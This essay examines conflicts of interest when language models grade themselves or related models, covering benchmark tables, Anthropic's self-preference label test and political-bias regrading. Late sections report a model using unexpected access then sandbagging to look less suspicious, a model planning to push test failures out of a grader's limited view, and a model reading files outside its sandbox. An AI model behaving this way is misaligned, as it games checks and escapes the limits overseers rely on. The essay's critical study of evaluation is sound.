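Published evaluations often have a model grade related models, and sometimes itself. No conflict-of-interest rule prevented this in the six examples below. The NAAIMES best-practice document is advisory.

Much of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic. The essay *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* criticises Anthropic's testing but calls the company more transparent than any other leading AI laboratory. In the evaluations described here, Anthropic lets Claude grade Claude, but it measures how much Claude favours work labelled as Claude's, regrades some results with a competitor's model, and tells readers which model did the grading.

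### Rankings that include the grader's relatives

Two of the six examples are Anthropic's own. One is a test of political even-handedness that compares Claude with other companies' models. The other, described in the *System Card* (2026) that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.8, measures how closely several Claude models follow Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for them.

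| Evaluation | Grader | Related candidates |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench study | GPT-4 | GPT-4 itself, GPT-3.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 itself, models trained on its answers |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | GPT-4-Turbo | OpenAI's GPT models |
| *SGHA* comparison | Claude Sonnet 4 and four others | A system running on Claude Opus |
| Political even-handedness | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself, Claude Opus 4.1 |
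| Adherence to the constitution | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 itself, three other Claude models |

In all six, the grader's scores for related models counted towards the result. The conflict was mildest in *SGHA*, where Claude was one of five graders.

If a benchmark keeps the same grader so that its scores stay comparable, a conflict of interest can arise later when the grader's developer enters a model. The benchmark maker should keep every candidate's replies, not just the scores, so that another grader can mark them all again. Regrading 50 models on 500 questions means 25,000 new grades, which is manageable for a program.

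### Regrading with a competitor's model

The political test checks whether a model gives equally good help with requests from opposite political sides. The grader reads the two responses together and decides whether they are even-handed. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

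Claude's grader placed two competitors above Claude, but that doesn't rule out self-preference. If Claude deserved 92%, a score of 95% would be too generous and would still leave it in third place.

To check Claude's grades, Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. GPT-5 was one of the models being graded, so it had its own conflict of interest, but it had no obvious reason to favour Claude. If each grader had strongly favoured its own company's models, their grades should have differed most for Claude and GPT-5. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the largest gap in even-handedness was instead for Llama 4, which neither company made.

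Anthropic's staff looked into the gap and found that the graders had applied different standards. GPT-5 passed some pairs that Claude failed. In some of these, one response was polite and neutral but never engaged with the request. In others, both responses were helpful but one had more depth or better evidence.

Claude's stricter reading seems closer to what most people mean by equal treatment, but neither grader can establish that. A few pairs labelled by people would be better evidence. The choice of standard can also favour a candidate even if the grader is unbiased. For example, if Anthropic trained Claude to give both sides equally detailed answers, Claude will do well under a grader that rewards equal detail.

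In notes published with the evaluation's code, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the same even-handedness verdict 92% of the time. It also reports 94% agreement for Claude Opus 4.1, but it is unclear whether the comparison was with GPT-5 or Sonnet. In a similar evaluation with human graders, agreement was 85%.

Much of the 92% agreement could be due to chance, because most responses pass. If each grader passed 90% of the pairs, close to the average of the six scores in the Axios report, chance alone would produce 82% agreement (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa would then be (0.92 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.56. Several studies of panels also found that models that agree with one another more than people do may share a standard that people don't.

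The sample is also too small to settle the order of the leading models. Even if every candidate had 250 graded pairs, the margin of error around a 90% rate would be almost 4 points, and only 2 points separate Claude from Gemini.

Claude's grade is a probability, which Anthropic converts to a yes or no with a cut-off, while GPT-5 returns its choice directly. Anthropic kept the cut-off at 0.5 for even-handedness but lowered it to 0.1 for a second measure, whether a response acknowledges opposing perspectives, because 0.1 best matched GPT-5's verdicts. Some of the graders' agreement on the second measure therefore comes from this adjustment. A team that tunes one grader to match another should measure their agreement on cases it didn't use for tuning, just as it would with human labels.

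OpenAI also tests its own models for political bias. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* reports that the company's GPT-5 models showed 30% less bias than earlier ones, and estimates that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of it. The comparison between generations can still hold if the method is equally lenient towards both, but leniency would make the 0.01% estimate too low. If the method missed nine biased responses in ten, an estimate of 0.01% would correspond to a true rate of 0.1%, so a reader needs to know the method's error rates before relying on the figure.

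### Anthropic's test for favouring Claude

Anthropic often has Claude models review transcripts of other Claude models at work. The company says it is concerned that a grader might "intentionally or accidentally" collude with a model that it recognises as itself or a related model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test for this.

The test uses invented transcripts of an AI agent doing tasks. In some, the agent does something unacceptable, such as misleading the user or giving itself extra permissions. The grader gives each transcript a score on a ten-point scale for how safely the agent behaved. The prompt attributes the transcript either to Claude or to another leading model, and the bias is the difference between the average scores under the two labels.

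One small model wrote all the transcripts, so both labels can be false. Anthropic chose a model different from every grader so that no grader could recognise its own work. The test has four versions, which vary whether the prompt reminds the grader that it is Claude and whether the grader may reason before scoring.

Anthropic has repeated the test with new models. The September 2026 results are in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards.

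| Grader | Extra points for transcripts labelled as Claude's |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Measurable, especially when reminded that it is Claude |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Less than 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Noticeable in three of the four versions |
| Claude Mythos Preview (earlier version) | Less than 0.1, not clearly different from zero |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Up to 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Not clearly different from zero in any version |
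| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.1, clearly different from zero |

The bias has risen and fallen across model releases. Opus 4.7 had more of it than Opus 4.6, and it came back in Mythos 5.1 after Opus 4.8 had shown none. A team that upgrades its grader should therefore repeat the test.

The largest figure is 0.4 points, for Opus 4.7. That is 4% of the scale, close to the 5% that Chae and colleagues found for the same model in their label test.

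A small average bias can still include serious mistakes. An average of 0.1 could mean that every score rose by 0.1, which would rarely matter, or that one transcript in 50 rose by 5 points, from a clear failure to a pass. For a safety check, Anthropic should also report how many unacceptable transcripts pass under each label.

### What the label test leaves out

The test measures the effect of telling graders who the author is. The prompt names the author, and the author is never the grader, so the graders have nothing to recognise, although Anthropic called this "self-recognition bias" in September.

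A grader may favour related models for reasons other than the label, such as a familiar style or a shared mistake. Changing the label can't detect either, because the transcripts stay the same. Suppose Claude overlooks 10% of the violations in other companies' transcripts and 20% of those in transcripts from Claude models, because it finds the same excuses convincing when it grades as when it acts. If changing the label affected neither rate, the test would measure zero bias, even though Claude missed violations by related models twice as often.

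The source of the transcripts adds to the difficulty because Anthropic describes it as a "Haiku-class" model, and Haiku is Anthropic's own smallest line of models. If the graders are lenient towards that family's style, they are equally lenient under both labels, so subtracting one average from the other removes the effect.

Anthropic could detect these biases by comparing Claude's false-pass rates on human-checked transcripts from Claude models and from competitors, without telling Claude which model wrote each one. This takes more work than swapping a label, but it would test Claude as Anthropic actually uses it for grading.

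### How Claude models grade other Claude models

To test adherence to the constitution, an investigator model created situations based on 40 parts of the constitution that give specific guidance, producing about 1,000 conversations for each candidate model. Opus 4.7 then scored each conversation from −3 to +3 on 15 qualities, including honesty and avoiding harm. Opus 4.8 ranked first or statistically tied for first on all 15.

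Anthropic warns that the scores "may inherit that model's biases", but doesn't think this greatly affected Opus 4.8's results, and refers readers to the label test. That test is less reassuring than it seems, because although Opus 4.8 showed no bias in it, the grader here was Opus 4.7, which had the larger bias.

All four candidates were Claude models, so a general preference for Claude would have helped them all and can't explain the ranking. A more plausible risk, which Anthropic also mentions, is that Opus 4.7 gives higher scores to the models that reason most like it, which could include its direct successor. To check this, Anthropic could do what it did for the political test and have another company's model rescore a sample, with people settling the cases where the graders differ.

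Anthropic's broadest safety test for Opus 4.8 has a similar structure. In 2,600 sessions, an investigator model tried to draw out bad behaviour from the model under test, and Claude models scored the result on several dozen qualities. Anthropic used two investigators, Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. It reports that the investigators generally agreed, and that switching between them never reversed a statistically significant difference between two models under test.

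Using two investigators helps check for the quirks of either one, but not for quirks they share. If their errors were as closely correlated as those of same-family graders in *SynthAVE*, the two would be equivalent to only about 1.3 independent graders. Anthropic compared Opus 4.8 with Mythos Preview and the ordinary Opus 4.7, so the investigators were also testing themselves or a close variant.

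People sometimes recheck Claude's verdicts. Anthropic checked Mythos Preview for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1,000 transcripts for signs of it, and a researcher read all 20 transcripts or parts of transcripts that scored above a low threshold. In one, the model had found a task's answers by using access it was not expected to use, then submitted a less accurate result to look less suspicious. Most of the others involved refusals, conflicting instructions, or chances to cheat that the model had taken or turned down. At least one was a false alarm, which Anthropic thinks happened because the grader saw only part of a long transcript.

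A low threshold for flagging transcripts makes sense when missing a case is worse than reading an extra transcript. But researchers who read only the flagged transcripts will find the grader's false alarms and none of the cases it missed, so they should also read a random sample of the rest.

### When Claude reviews Anthropic's own report

Anthropic also asked a Claude model, Mythos Preview, to check the company's account of its safety tests for Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the chapter on alignment, which covers whether Opus 4.8 behaves as intended, and access to many of the internal chat channels where staff had discussed the results. It asked Mythos Preview whether the draft misrepresented anything important or left out serious concerns, and requested a short opinion for publication.

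Mythos Preview called the draft broadly accurate and found no false statements and no sign of omissions in bad faith. It also raised three criticisms:

- The draft could have said more clearly that no evaluation tested specifically for gaming the training process, which means behaving in whatever way earns a high score instead of doing the task as intended.
- It could have connected two pieces of evidence about the model stopping work early and presenting this as a matter of principle.
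- Anthropic needed to confirm that one claim about late training applied to the version it was releasing.

Anthropic published the opinion and agreed that better measurements of the first problem would be desirable.

The criticisms are more informative than the praise because staff can check each one against the draft and the internal discussions. They can't check the overall verdict this way. The model that wrote it is related to both the model under test and the models that did much of the grading, so it may miss whatever they missed.

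Anthropic could measure the reviewer's reliability with anchor cases. It could take 20 copies of an old draft, remove a different known concern from each, and count how many of the omissions the reviewer finds. If the reviewer found only 12, its report of no serious omissions would be much weaker evidence than if it found 19.

In an earlier attempt at the exercise, Claude found its own review of the Opus 4.7 report in the company's records and wrote something very similar. Anthropic then told it not to read or rely on earlier reviews. Teams should take the same precaution with any grader that can search their files, because a grader that copies earlier verdicts can appear consistent.

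### When a model can affect how it is graded

A recusal rule normally covers scoring, but a model can also affect a result through the software that produces the scores. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes the AI commentator Peter Wildeford, who objected that Opus 4.6 and other Claude models had done much of the evaluation of Opus 4.6. Wildeford pointed out that Anthropic, short of time, had also used Opus 4.6 to fix faults in the company's evaluation software. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* makes the same criticism and argues that Anthropic admits the circularity without resolving it.

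Neither account describes any sign that Opus 4.6 biased the results, and fixing software is ordinary work for a coding model. But a change to an evaluation program can affect every score, unlike a single biased verdict. A team that lets a candidate work on its grading code should have a person read the changes and run the anchor cases before and after. If the pass rate on those cases changes after a repair meant to fix a crash, someone needs to find out why.

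Candidates can also try to influence a grader directly. In one case Anthropic describes, a grader would not let Opus 4.8 stop while tests were failing. The grader could read only the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript. Opus 4.8 opened the program that ran the grader and concluded that the grader was wrong to reject its work. It then planned to avoid the word "failed" and print enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of the grader's view.

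Anthropic calls such attempts very rare. A grader from another company would have been just as easy to fool, since it would have read the same 400 kilobytes. The remedy here is to block the candidate's access to the grading program and send the test results directly to the grader, instead of relying on the candidate's transcript for them.

### What outside testers add

Anthropic also gives its models to outside organisations before release. The UK AI Security Institute and the company Andon Labs tested Opus 4.8, and the research organisation METR helped test Mythos 5.1. Outside testers usually have less time and access than the developer, but they choose their own tasks and can use their own graders.

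Some recent cases show the value of outside evaluation. Anthropic writes that outside evaluators, not the internal evaluations in its report, caught the incidents it disclosed earlier in 2026 from cybersecurity tests of its models. An outside partner also found Mythos 5.1 reading files outside the closed environment it was supposed to work in. Anthropic rates that incident as low severity.

These cases don't show that Claude graded related models too leniently, because a grader can judge only the transcripts it receives. Anthropic says its main internal test has little coverage of very long tasks or of several agents working together, and using an unrelated grader would not have added those situations. A developer that wants independent results therefore needs outsiders to choose some of the tasks as well as mark the answers.
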